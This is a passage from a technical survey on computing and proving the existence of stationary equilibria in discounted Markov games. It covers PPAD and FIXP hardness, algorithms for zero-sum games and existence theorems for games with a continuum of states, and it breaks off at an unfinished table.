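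Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, also allow several controllers in one state, if one of them is chosen at random and the next state depends only on that player's action. The argument still works because the transition probabilities are again a sum of one-player terms.

Collapse fails if two players control a transition jointly, as Kalogiannis and Panageas show with a three-player game. In a simpler example, two players can each take 1 from a third. If both take, each must pay the third player 8 at the next stage. The game then ends, and the discount factor is $\gamma = \tfrac12$. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two takes, so that each earns ½ on average. If one player follows the coin, the other would earn $1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = -1$ by always taking and 0 by never taking, so both prefer to follow it.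 But if each player took independently with probability ½, taking would again be worth −1, and both would rather abstain.

Collapse does not make value iteration converge. Adding a third player who never has a choice and pays the other two their rewards makes the keep/send game satisfy both of Kalogiannis and Panageas's conditions. But the first two players face the same choices as before, so the updates still cycle. Park and colleagues also use a passive third player in their hardness proof.

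To use collapse as an algorithm, one can cut the game off at a distant date, find a coarse correlated equilibrium by working backwards from the end, and separate it into independent strategies. This gives an approximate Nash equilibrium in Markov strategies that depend on the date. Finding stationary strategies requires more structure. In *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) prove that if a game has equilibrium collapse and the same player controls the transitions in every state, a version of gradient ascent finds a stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

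### Iterating on sets of payoffs

A selection rule keeps only one equilibrium at each state. The alternative, which goes back to Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's work on repeated games, keeps them all. For each state $s$, let $W(s)$ be a set of payoff vectors, with one number per player. The updated set at $s$ contains every payoff vector that the players can get by choosing actions now and receiving continuation payoffs from $W(s')$ at the next state $s'$, such that no player gains by deviating. The continuation payoffs may depend on the players' current actions, so they can reward or punish those actions.

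*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) analyses this method for correlated equilibria in which players receive a private recommendation at each stage. The update is not a contraction, but it is monotone: a larger set of continuation payoffs supports a larger set of payoffs today. If the iteration starts from a box that contains every feasible payoff, each set lies inside the one before. The sets are closed, bounded and nonempty, so their intersection is nonempty. This intersection is exactly the set of payoffs of all correlated equilibria, including history-dependent ones. It is also the greatest fixed point of the update, which contains all other fixed points.

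The result of repeated updates depends on the set they start from. In a market that never slumps, with $\gamma = \tfrac12$, if the only available continuation payoff is 4 for each firm, then holding earns 6 against a firm that holds and cutting earns 7. Both firms therefore cut and get $2 + \tfrac12\cdot 4 = 4$. The single point $(4,4)$ is a fixed point, so updates that start there stay there. If the set contains both $(8,8)$ and $(4,4)$, the firms can continue with $(8,8)$ after both hold and with $(4,4)$ otherwise. Holding then earns $4 + 4 = 8$ and cutting earns $5 + 2 = 7$. Updating a set that contains both points therefore keeps both, so they remain in all the sets that shrink down from the box.

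But, as with tit-for-tat, the firms can earn 8 in that market only if they remember whether anyone has cut. Balbus and colleagues likewise object that the Abreu–Pearce–Stacchetti method concerns equilibria with long memory and gives little information about stationary ones.

Stopping after finitely many updates leaves a set that is slightly too large, so Gan and Majumdar accept strategies from which a player could gain up to $\delta$ by deviating. This lets them find a correlated equilibrium whose value on a chosen objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the best exact equilibrium's, in time polynomial in the size of the game and in $(1/(\varepsilon\delta(1-\gamma)))^{n+1}$ for $n$ players. Earlier versions of the method, starting with Murray and Gordon's of 2007, lacked either a stopping rule or a full proof of soundness.

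In the keep/send game, the limiting set for state 1 contains the stationary equilibrium's payoffs, $(4, 16/3)$, and all five payoff pairs from the cyclic equilibrium. A stationary equilibrium gives one payoff point per state, and the update can reproduce these points using only those points. Shrinking the sets never removes them, but it also doesn't distinguish them from payoffs that require strategies with memory.

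## How hard it is to compute a stationary equilibrium

The cycles in the keep/send game rule out one way of finding a stationary equilibrium, but another method might still find one quickly. Complexity theorists judge a method by how its running time grows with the length of the game's description, which includes every digit of the rewards, probabilities and discount factors. They call a method efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in that length.

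### What each proof gives a computer

For MDPs, teams and zero-sum games, the existence proof also gives an algorithm, which is to repeat the Bellman or Shapley update. Cutting the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting size takes at most about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ updates. A millionfold reduction takes at most 20 updates at $\gamma = \tfrac12$, but the bound is about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ at $\gamma = 1 - 2^{-50}$, which takes only 50 binary digits to write down. The bound can therefore be exponential in the length of the problem's description, as Soleymani and Farina (2026) point out in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*.

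With one player, linear programming finds an optimal policy in polynomial time for any $\gamma$, even when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The same holds for a team if the description of the game lists every joint action.

The fixed-point proofs for general payoffs do not give a method for computing an equilibrium, and checking every profile on a grid is infeasible. In a game with 50 states where one player chooses between two actions in each state, a profile consists of 50 probabilities, so a grid with only ten values for each probability contains $10^{50}$ profiles.

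### The end of a line

Problems are usually shown to be hard by proving them NP-hard, but that theory is built around questions whose answer may be yes or no. A stationary equilibrium always exists, so it is more natural to compare finding one with other search problems that always have a solution. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for this purpose in the 1990s, in terms of a single puzzle.

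Suppose the vertices of a directed graph are all the strings of $n$ binary digits, and each vertex has at most one edge going in and at most one going out. The graph then consists of separate lines and loops. It is given only by two short programs, one that computes the vertex after any given vertex and one that computes the vertex before. Given a vertex where a line starts, the task is to find any other vertex where a line starts or ends. One must exist, because a line in a finite graph has to end somewhere, but following the line may take nearly $2^n$ steps.

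PPAD is the class of search problems that translate efficiently into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. An efficient algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Researchers doubt that one exists, and *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) even assumes that the puzzle takes exponential time.

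Brouwer's theorem leads to the same puzzle. Take a continuous map from a triangle to itself and cut the triangle into tiny ones. Colour each corner of a tiny triangle 1, 2 or 3, according to which corner of the large triangle the map moves it away from. If a tiny triangle has all three colours, the map moves its corners in incompatible directions. A continuous map moves nearby points in nearly the same way, so it must barely move these corners.

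A triangle with all three colours can be found by walking through doors, where a door is an edge between colours 1 and 2. A triangle with all three colours has one door, and any other triangle with a door has exactly two. We can arrange for the outer border to have a single door. A walk that enters there and leaves each triangle by its other door never returns to a triangle and can't get out, so it must end in a triangle with all three colours. This walk is the line in the graph whose vertices are the tiny triangles.

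### Approximate equilibria with general payoffs

An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Hansen and Nie credit Deng and colleagues, and separately Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, with proving that finding a stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is in PPAD. This fits the Brouwer proof, since Nash's map adapted to Markov games is easy to compute and any profile it barely moves is an approximate equilibrium.

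Computing a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard when players move simultaneously, because the single-state case includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-off game, which is PPAD-complete.

When players take turns, each state is easy to solve given the continuation values, because one player just picks the best action. But finding a stationary equilibrium of the whole game is still hard. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding a stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constant $\varepsilon$, even with two players who take turns and $\gamma = \tfrac12$. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved a similar result for games whose number of players grows with the size of the game.

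The result extends to stationary coarse correlated equilibria, in which a common device draws the joint action from a distribution that depends only on the state. Linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of a one-off game efficiently, but correlation doesn't make the problem easier in Markov games where players take turns. Only one player acts in each state of such a game, so there are no actions to correlate and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

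*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* shows that the hardness doesn't come only from this collapse. It studies two-player games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions, so the device can correlate their actions. Finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player and a fixed discount factor.

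Daskalakis and colleagues' hardness result is unconditional when the limit on players' gains from deviating applies at every starting state. If the limit applies only to the average over random starting states, players can play badly in a few states and still meet it. The proof then relies on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which roughly says that PPAD problems stay hard even when a solution may violate a small fixed share of the constraints. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among the results of an OpenAI model. If that theorem covers the form of the conjecture used here, the hardness result for the weaker notion is unconditional too.

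### Logic gates made of players

Hansen and Nie found a much simpler hardness proof in 2025, which also gives a definite value of $\varepsilon$. They translate a PPAD-complete problem about logic circuits into a game. Every node of the circuit becomes a state in which one player chooses between actions 0 and 1. The node has value 0 if the probability of action 1 is close to 0, value 1 if it is close to 1, and is undecided otherwise.

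A NOT gate shows how this works. Suppose Player 2 chooses in state $u$, and Player 1 receives 1 there whenever Player 2 plays action 1. In state $v$, Player 1 can either move to $u$ (action 0) or collect a fixed reward of 0.6 at the next stage, after which the game pays nothing (action 1). Let $\gamma = \tfrac12$, and multiply discounted payoffs by $1-\gamma$, so that the fixed reward is worth 0.15. If Player 2 plays action 1 with probability $p$, moving to $u$ is worth at least $p/4$, and at most $1/12$ more than that, because Player 1 may earn something later. At $p = 0$ moving is worth at most 0.083, so Player 1 plays action 1. At $p = 1$ it is worth at least 0.25, so Player 1 plays action 0, and in both cases the action at $v$ is the opposite of the action at $u$.

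Two other gates are enough for the rest. An OR gate moves at random to one of two states. A PURIFY gate copies one node into two. The copies have different fixed rewards, so one switches from 0 to 1 at a lower $p$ than the other, and at least one has a clear value even if the input is undecided.

The circuit problem is hard because the gates may form loops. If $v$ is the opposite of $u$ and $u$ copies $v$, no assignment of 0s and 1s works, and both nodes must stay undecided. As in the keep/send game, no pair of pure actions is stable for the players in these two states, so they have to randomise in equilibrium.

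With rewards between 0 and 1, the reduction proves hardness at $\gamma = \tfrac12$ for every error below $(3-2\sqrt2)/288$, or about 0.0006, even if the players strictly alternate and never have more than two actions. It leaves open whether one can efficiently find a profile from which nobody gains more than, say, 0.01 by deviating. Hansen and Nie name a higher threshold as a goal for further work.

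### Exact equilibria

In the zero-sum game with value $(\sqrt{17}-3)/2$, both players must use irrational probabilities. Hansen and Nie prove that if two players take turns and the numbers defining the game are rational, the game has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities, even with general payoffs. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

The search finds the values first, and the probabilities are computed afterwards. In the keep/send equilibrium, Player 1 is indifferent in state 1 and can, by mixing, give Player 2 any value there between 4 and 6. The search can therefore leave out the mixture and only require that Player 2's value in state 1 lie in that range. Once it finds the value 16/3, the probability of sending can be calculated from that value.

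Without the mixtures, the search needs only addition, maxima, minima and multiplication by constants. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that the problems of finding fixed points of maps built from these operations make up the class PPAD. If the maps may also multiply and divide variables, the class is FIXP. FIXP includes the problem of finding an exact stationary equilibrium of any finite discounted game, and *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cites the result that computing an exact Nash equilibrium is FIXP-complete even for three-player one-off games.

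The trick fails with three players because a single mixture then fixes the values of two other players, so those values can't be chosen separately. Hansen and Nie construct three-player games with a unique, irrational stationary equilibrium. The following version has simpler payoffs.

Three players sit in a circle and take turns, with $\gamma = \tfrac12$. Each can pass the move to the next player for no reward or stop the game. A player who stops gets 1, the player who moved just before in the circle gets 4, and the third gets nothing. A player who expects the next one to stop prefers to pass, since $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2$ is more than 1. A player who expects the next one to pass prefers to stop, because passing is then worth at most $\tfrac18$. If anyone played deterministically, stopping and passing would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible with three players. So all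 three randomise. If each passes with probability $x$, indifference requires

$$1 = 2(1-x) + \tfrac18 x^2, \qquad\text{so } x = 8 - 2\sqrt{14} \approx 0.517,$$

and the three indifference equations have no other solution between 0 and 1.

With a fourth player, such games can encode SQRTSUM, the problem of deciding whether $\sqrt{a_1} + \dots + \sqrt{a_n}$ is at most $t$ for given whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $t$. The sum may be so close to $t$ that telling them apart takes a great many digits, and in 2025 nobody had a polynomial-time method. Hansen and Nie let the fourth player choose between a fixed reward and a lottery over $n$ three-player games, each paying the fourth player an amount that involves one of the square roots. They set the odds and the fixed reward so that the fourth player prefers the lottery exactly when the sum exceeds $t$. Computing the equilibrium therefore solves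 SQRTSUM. In October 2025 it was open whether turn-taking games with three or more players are also FIXP-hard.

### Giving up stationarity

The hardness disappears in turn-taking games if strategies may depend on the date. Take $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and rewards between 0 and 1 again. On the scale of a single reward, everything after the eleventh stage is worth at most $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. Suppose the players work backwards from the eleventh stage, picking the best action at each stage given what follows, and play anything after that. Then no player can gain more than 0.0005 by deviating, from any starting state. This Markov profile takes only eleven easy rounds to compute, whereas finding a stationary profile of the same accuracy is PPAD-hard by Hansen and Nie's theorem.

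Working backwards amounts to evaluating a circuit without loops, since each stage depends only on later ones. A stationary profile has to be consistent with itself, which introduces loops. Working backwards avoids them, but its guarantee covers deviations planned at the start, not what the players do after the eleven stages.

When players move simultaneously and have general payoffs, each step of backward induction requires finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game, so Nash equilibria remain hard to compute. Coarse correlated equilibria can be computed efficiently by solving a linear program at each state and date. The number of stages needed grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$, as with Bellman updates.

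Players who don't know the rewards and transitions can learn such an equilibrium from repeated play. If the players share a source of randomness, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues needs an amount of data that grows only linearly with the number of players. Earlier algorithms either needed data that grew exponentially with the number of players or produced strategies that depend on the whole history.

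### Zero-sum games

Zero-sum games are probably easier. When players move simultaneously, finding exact optimal strategies is SQRTSUM-hard, but approximating the values is in UEOPL, a subclass of PPAD whose problems have only one line, with a measure of progress that rises along it. When players take turns, strategy iteration, the family of methods that includes Hoffman and Karp's, solves the games in polynomial time for any fixed $\gamma$, so they can be hard only when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

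*A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (Qiao and Yao, 2026) shows that strategy iteration can take exponentially many iterations when $\gamma$ varies, even in games without chance moves. The result covers two rules for choosing the next improvement. Dantzig's rule makes the switch with the largest one-stage gain. Modified simplex makes the switch that most increases the sum of all values after the opponent has adjusted.

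On one game with 126 states, Dantzig's rule makes 2,097,130 switches. The opponent can send play back to the start at certain points, which hides the real size of each improvement, and the successive strategies follow the pattern of a binary counter. If the opponent can't send play back, 20 switches are enough. A second family of games, with twice as many states, is also hard for both rules and for any alternation between them.

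These results are about the rules and don't show that the games themselves are hard to solve. The construction behind the 126-state example uses a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$ of at least about 17 billion, but solving the game one component at a time takes a number of operations proportional to the game's size.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every turn-taking zero-sum game without chance moves, for any discount factor. The algorithm tracks what each player's current strategy guarantees and in every round halves the largest gap between the two guarantees. The possible gaps fall on a limited number of scales, so the gap reaches zero after polynomially many rounds. The method extends to games with a fixed number $k$ of chance states, but the exponent of the polynomial grows like $2^k$.

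In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina gave a quasipolynomial algorithm that works for any number of chance states. Its running time is $n$ raised to a power of $\log n$. The algorithm solves turn-taking games exactly and approximates the values when players move simultaneously. It keeps a cube that contains the fixed point of the Shapley operator and shortens every side by an eighth in each round, instead of iterating the operator. In each coordinate, one of the two opposite faces is at least half a side away from the fixed point, so it can move inwards without excluding that point. Most of the computation goes into finding that face. The running time depends on $1/(1-\gamma)$ only through its logarithm.

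When Soleymani and Farina wrote, no one knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate the fixed point of any such contraction. Such an algorithm would solve both kinds of zero-sum game in polynomial time, though only approximately when the players move simultaneously.

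## Games with a continuum of states: the missing convexity and the conditions that replace it

Stationary equilibria always exist when there are finitely or countably many states and rewards are bounded. But economists usually describe prices, fish stocks and household wealth by real numbers, so their games have uncountably many states. Rounding the state to a grid gives a finite game, which has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. As the grid becomes finer, however, the equilibrium strategies may vary faster from one grid point to the next, and their limit need not be an equilibrium.

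### The usual assumptions

Nowak, in *N–Person Stochastic Games*, and He and Sun work with nearly the same assumptions, which are standard in this literature:

- Each player's set of actions is finite, or at least a compact metric space.
- Rewards are bounded, measurable in the state and continuous in the joint action.
- One fixed probability measure $\lambda$ on the states gives every transition a density: the next state lies in a set $E$ with probability $\int_E q(s' \mid s,a)\,\lambda(ds')$.
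- The density varies continuously with the joint action, in the sense that $\int |q(s' \mid s,a^k) - q(s' \mid s,a)|\,\lambda(ds')$ goes to zero when $a^k \to a$.

With finitely many actions, the last condition holds automatically. Rewards and densities need not be continuous in the state. As in zero-sum games with infinitely many states, strategies must be measurable functions of the state.

The third assumption rules out deterministic motion. If next year's fish stock is exactly 1.2 times whatever the fishers leave, each choice leads to a single stock with certainty, and no single $\lambda$ can give positive weight to uncountably many stocks. The assumption holds if the weather also multiplies the stock by a random factor with a smooth distribution. The assumption also means that a set of states with $\lambda$-measure zero (a null set) does not affect continuation payoffs, because play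 enters it with probability zero after the first stage.

### Where the finite proof breaks

Fink's proof needs a compact set of strategy profiles. With countably many states, a diagonal procedure finds a subsequence that converges at every state, but this procedure fails when there are uncountably many. For example, let the states be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the $k$-th strategy play left where the $k$-th binary digit of the state is 0 and right where it is 1. Every subsequence of these strategies switches between left and right infinitely often at almost every state.

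The set of strategies is compact only under weak convergence, which concerns averages over states. Functions $f_k$ converge weakly to $f$ if $\int f_k g\,d\lambda \to \int f g\,d\lambda$ for every integrable $g$. The digit strategies converge weakly to tossing a fair coin at every state, because any fixed interval, however short, contains both digits in nearly equal shares once $k$ is large.

But weak convergence does not respect products. If two players who want to match both follow the $k$-th digit, they match at every state, for every $k$. In the limit, each tosses a separate coin, and they match half the time. A limit of best replies may therefore not be a best reply to the limit of the other player's strategies.

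Only products of two players' probabilities at the same state cause this trouble. A player's probability also multiplies an expected continuation value, but expected continuation values converge at every state, so that product converges to the right limit. Fink's proof therefore still works if every reward and transition probability is a sum of terms that each involve one player's action. Games in which the players take turns are a special case. Nowak's chapter lists both classes among those known to have stationary equilibria. *Existence of p-equilibrium and optimal stationary strategies in stochastic games* (Himmelberg, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 1976) contains an early theorem of this kind, which requires similar separability conditions and gives an equilibrium from almost every starting state.

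For other games, one can try to find the values first. Let $v$ assign to each state one continuation value per player, and let $P_v(s)$ be the set of payoff vectors of the Nash equilibria of the one-shot game at $s$. Let $R(v)$ be the set of measurable selections from $P_v$, meaning measurable functions $w$ with $w(s) \in P_v(s)$ at almost every state. By a standard theorem, at least one exists.

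*If $v$ belongs to $R(v)$, the game has a stationary equilibrium with values $v$ at almost every state.*

At each state $s$ where $v(s)$ is an equilibrium payoff of the one-shot game, the players use an equilibrium with that payoff, and these equilibria can be chosen measurably. On the null set of remaining states, they use any equilibrium of the one-shot game, and we change $v$ to match its payoff. This change alters no continuation payoff, so by the one-stage test these strategies form a stationary equilibrium.

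If $v^k$ converges weakly to $v$, then the continuation payoff $\int v^k q\,d\lambda$ converges to $\int v q\,d\lambda$ at every state and joint action. The bounded value functions form a compact convex set. But the Fan–Glicksberg extension of Kakutani's theorem also requires $R$ to have convex values and a closed graph, and $R$ has neither.

Take two players who decide at every stage whether to join a project. If both join, each gets 1, and otherwise both get 0. The next state is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ whatever they do, and the discount factor is $\gamma = \tfrac12$. Each one-shot game has exactly two equilibria, one where both join and one where both stay out, because a player strictly prefers to join whenever the other joins with positive probability. If the average continuation value is 1, the Nash payoffs are therefore $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ at every state, and $R(v)$ consists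 of the measurable functions that take only these two values.

The constant functions ½ and 3/2 belong to $R(v)$, but their average, the constant 1, does not, so $R(v)$ is not convex. It isn't weakly closed either, because the functions in $R(v)$ that equal 3/2 where the $k$-th digit is 1, and ½ elsewhere, converge weakly to the constant 1 as $k$ grows. If we measure distance by the average absolute difference instead, any two of these functions are ½ apart, so the set of value functions is no longer compact.

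The project game does have stationary equilibria. In one, both players always join and the value is 2. The game therefore shows only that the fixed-point theorem does not apply to $R$. A game by Levy and McLennan satisfies all the assumptions above and has no stationary equilibrium, so those assumptions do not guarantee existence.

### A public signal

The first way to make the payoff sets convex is to add a public signal. At the start of every stage, all players see a new random number $\xi$, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, that has no effect on rewards or transitions. The players can use it to randomize jointly, which replaces $P_v(s)$ with its convex hull $\operatorname{co} P_v(s)$, the set of all weighted averages of its points. We write $\operatorname{co} R(v)$ for the set of measurable selections from these larger sets.

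The correspondence $\operatorname{co} R$ has convex values, and Nowak's chapter proves that its graph is closed. Let $v^k \to v$ and $w^k \to w$ weakly, with $w^k \in \operatorname{co} R(v^k)$. By a theorem of Mazur, some averages of the $w^k$, formed from later and later terms, converge to $w$ at almost every state $s$. The one-shot games converge, so for every $\varepsilon > 0$, $w^k(s)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\operatorname{co} P_v(s)$ once $k$ is large. The points within $\varepsilon$ of a convex set form a convex set, so the averages also lie within $\varepsilon$ of $\operatorname{co} P_v(s)$. Hence $w(s) \in \operatorname{co} P_v(s)$. This step would fail without the convex hull. For example, if $P_v(s) = \{\tfrac12, \tfrac32\}$, averages of its points can lie outside the set.

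The Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives a $v'$ with $v'(s) \in \operatorname{co} P_{v'}(s)$ at almost every state. With $n$ players, $v'(s)$ is then a weighted average of at most $n+1$ Nash payoffs, by Carathéodory's theorem. If the weights at some state are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the players use the first equilibrium when the signal $\xi$ is at most 0.2, the second when $0.2 < \xi \le 0.7$ and the third otherwise. For each value of $\xi$ they play an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so nobody gains by deviating. In the project game, joining exactly when $\xi \le \tfrac12$ gives the value 1.

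Nowak and Raghavan proved this theorem in *Existence of Stationary Correlated Equilibria with Symmetric Information for Discounted Stochastic Games* (1992). The equilibrium is correlated only in a weak sense, because everyone sees the same signal and the players randomise among Nash equilibria. He and Sun still consider it a drawback that the signal is unrelated to the game.

Duffie, Geanakoplos and colleagues (1994), in *Stationary Markov Equilibria*, independently reached a related result. They add the players' current mixed actions and continuation values to the state, where they serve as public messages, and today's message can influence tomorrow's. The proof starts from equilibria of finite-horizon versions of the game and shows that some compact set of extended states contains everything needed to continue play forever.

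Duffie and colleagues make stronger assumptions. Rewards and transitions must be continuous in the state as well, and any event that has positive probability after one state and joint action must have positive probability after every other. These assumptions give the equilibrium an ergodic distribution, so if the first state is drawn from that distribution, the long-run frequencies of states converge to it. Econometricians rely on this property when they estimate a model from one long record. Duffie and colleagues knew of no game that met these assumptions but lacked an equilibrium without messages.

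### Approximate equilibria

The second repair is to keep the original game and allow small gains from deviating. Nowak (1985), in *Existence of equilibrium stationary strategies in discounted noncooperative stochastic games*, proved that a stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium exists for every $\varepsilon > 0$ under essentially the usual assumptions. Whitt had shown this in 1980 for rewards and transitions that are uniformly continuous in the state.

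A short argument shows why approximation is so much easier. Suppose the players have the same actions at every state and no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value. The reward functions and densities form a separable space, meaning one with a countable dense subset, so we can split the states into countably many measurable pieces such that, for every joint action, rewards and densities differ by at most $\delta$ within a piece. We then choose one state in each piece and give the whole piece that state's rewards and transitions. The modified game has in effect countably many states, so it has a stationary equilibrium that is constant on every piece.

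To use it in the original game, one has to bound the effect of the modification. Values never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so one-shot payoffs change by at most $\delta + \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$, and total values by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. This applies both to what a player earns by following the profile and to the best it can earn by deviating. No player can therefore gain more than

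$$\frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the original game. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $200\delta$, so pieces with $\delta = 0.0005$ give a 0.1-equilibrium.

In a finite game, letting $\delta$ go to zero would produce an exact equilibrium as a limit point. With a continuum of states, the pieces shrink as $\delta$ does, and the strategies can oscillate like the digit strategies, whose limit makes sense only with a public coin. Conversely, Duffie and colleagues remark that if no state is isolated, every payoff of their equilibria with messages is a limit of payoffs of $\varepsilon$-equilibria. Neighbouring states can replace the messages, since players who join where the hundredth digit of the state is 1 coordinate almost as if they had tossed a public coin.

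Another way to capture such limits is to allow more kinds of randomisation. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, replace ordinary mixed strategies with finitely additive ones, whose probabilities add up over finitely many disjoint events but not necessarily over infinitely many. Every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium. For a Markov game with a fixed starting state, one could apply this to complete stationary plans, but the equilibrium would be a one-time mixture over plans, not a stationary strategy.

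Work on computation still relies on existence results for approximate equilibria. Mavroforas and Roosta (2026), in *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions*, study games whose next state is an unknown function of the current state and actions plus normally distributed noise. They cite Nowak's theorem to show that the $\varepsilon$-equilibrium they look for exists. To find one, they divide a large box of states into small cells, merge everything outside the box into one extra state and solve the resulting finite game. By a result of Saldi and colleagues, if the grid is fine enough and the box large enough, an equilibrium of the finite game is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original game from every starting state in a chosen bounded region.

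The players also have to learn the drift from one uninterrupted run of play. For a fixed profile, Mavroforas and Roosta bound the resulting error in values by $\sqrt2\,\gamma M/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the square root of the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $M$ is the largest reward and the divergence measures how far the estimated transition distribution is from the true one. With $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is about 127. Their convergence theorem also assumes that a small change in the model changes the computed equilibrium only a little. The jump at a tie in the keep/send game shows that this assumption is demanding.

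Stationary approximate equilibria and stationary weak correlated equilibria also exist when players must keep certain expected totals within limits, as Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) prove in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*.

### Noise in the state

The third repair restricts the transitions so that the state itself provides the signal. Duggan (2012), in *Noisy Stochastic Games*, assumes that the state has two parts, $h$ and $z$, where $z$ is noise. No single value of $z$ has positive probability, and the previous state and actions affect the distribution of $z$ only through the new $h$. The noise may influence rewards and later transitions. In a fishing game, $h$ could be the fish stock and $z$ this season's price.

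A player's expected continuation value then depends on $v(h,z)$ only through its average over the noise $z$ at each $h$. The convexified problem gives a function $v'$ for which each $v'(h,z)$ is an average of Nash payoffs. At each $h$, we can replace $v'$ with a function $v^*$ that has the same average over $z$ but takes only Nash payoffs of the same one-shot games. This leaves all expected continuation values unchanged, so the one-shot games are also unchanged and $P_{v^*} = P_{v'}$. Therefore $v^*$ is a selection from $P_{v^*}$, which makes it a fixed point of $R$.

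In the project game the whole state is noise. The convexified solution is $v' = 1$, the average of ½ and 3/2. To get the same average without a coin, let $v^*$ be, for example, 3/2 when $z \le \tfrac12$ and ½ otherwise. The corresponding equilibrium is to join exactly when $z \le \tfrac12$. If the project pays $2z$ instead of 1, tossing a coin at every state earns ½ per stage on average. Joining whenever $z \le 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$ earns the same, because $\int_0^{1/\sqrt2} 2z\,dz = \tfrac12$. In general, Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that the noise values can be divided to give the required average. A public signal is the special case in which the noise does not affect payoffs.

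The replacement can work even if the players influence the distribution of the whole state. Suppose the next state of the project game is drawn either from the uniform distribution or from the density $2z$, with probabilities that depend on the current state and actions. The interval from 0 to ½ no longer works, since it has probability ½ under the first distribution and ¼ under the second. But the interval from ¼ to ¾ has probability ½ under both. If the players join exactly when the state is in that interval, the expected continuation value is 1 whatever they do, and their strategies form a stationary equilibrium.

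With a third possible density, $3z^2$, they need a set made of more separate intervals. Joining when $z$ is between 1/8 and 3/8, between 4/8 and 5/8, or above 7/8 gives probability ½ under all three densities. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that such a set exists for any finite number of densities.

### He and Sun's theorem

He and Sun combine the two ideas, noise that is independent of the past given part of the state, and finitely many fixed densities. Let $\mathcal G$ stand for partial information about the next state (formally, a sub-σ-algebra of the measurable sets). A game has a *decomposable coarser transition kernel* if its densities have the form

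$$q(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} q_j(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho_j(s')$$

with finitely many nonnegative terms, and if

- each $q_j(s' \mid s,a)$ depends on the next state $s'$ only through the information in $\mathcal G$;
- $\mathcal G$ always leaves something open: there is no event of positive probability on which $\mathcal G$ reveals everything about the state, up to null sets. Such an event would be a $\mathcal G$-atom.

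The factors $\rho_j$ may use all the information in $s'$, but they cannot depend on the current state or the actions. In He and Sun's example, the state is a point $(h,r)$ in the unit square, and the density of the next state $(h',r')$ is

$$\frac{h'+h}{2/3+h}\,h' + \frac{2h'+r}{1+r}\,r'.$$

Together, these densities determine both coordinates of the next state. But the fractions depend only on $h'$, and $r'$ enters only through a fixed factor, so the condition holds with $\mathcal G$ the information about $h'$.

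*Every discounted Markov game that satisfies the usual assumptions and has a decomposable coarser transition kernel has a stationary equilibrium.*

The proof repeats the replacement step with conditional averages. Write $\mathbb E[\,\cdot \mid \mathcal G]$ for the average given the information in $\mathcal G$. Since $q_j$ depends only on that information,

$$\int v(s')\,q(s' \mid s,a)\,\lambda(ds') = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \int \mathbb E[v\rho_j \mid \mathcal G](s')\; q_j(s' \mid s,a)\,\lambda(ds').$$

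Continuation payoffs therefore depend on $v$ only through the $J$ functions $\mathbb E[v\rho_j \mid \mathcal G]$.

Dynkin and Evstigneev showed in the 1970s that if there is no $\mathcal G$-atom, the selections from a measurable, bounded family of closed sets, one per state, have the same conditional averages given $\mathcal G$ as the selections from the sets' convex hulls. He and Sun again start with $v'$ from the convexified problem and apply this theorem to the sets of vectors $(w, w\rho_1(s), \dots, w\rho_J(s))$ with $w \in P_{v'}(s)$. They obtain a selection $v^*$ from $P_{v'}$ with $\mathbb E[v^*\rho_j \mid \mathcal G] = \mathbb E[v'\rho_j \mid \mathcal G]$ for every $j$. The one-shot games are the same for $v^*$ as for $v'$, so $v^*$ is a fixed point of $R$.

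Several earlier theorems follow, including one by Parthasarathy and Sinha from 1989 for finite action sets and transitions that do not depend on the current state, and one by Nowak from 2003 for mixtures of fixed measures:

| Class of games | Information in $\mathcal G$ | Number of terms $J$ |
|---|---|---|
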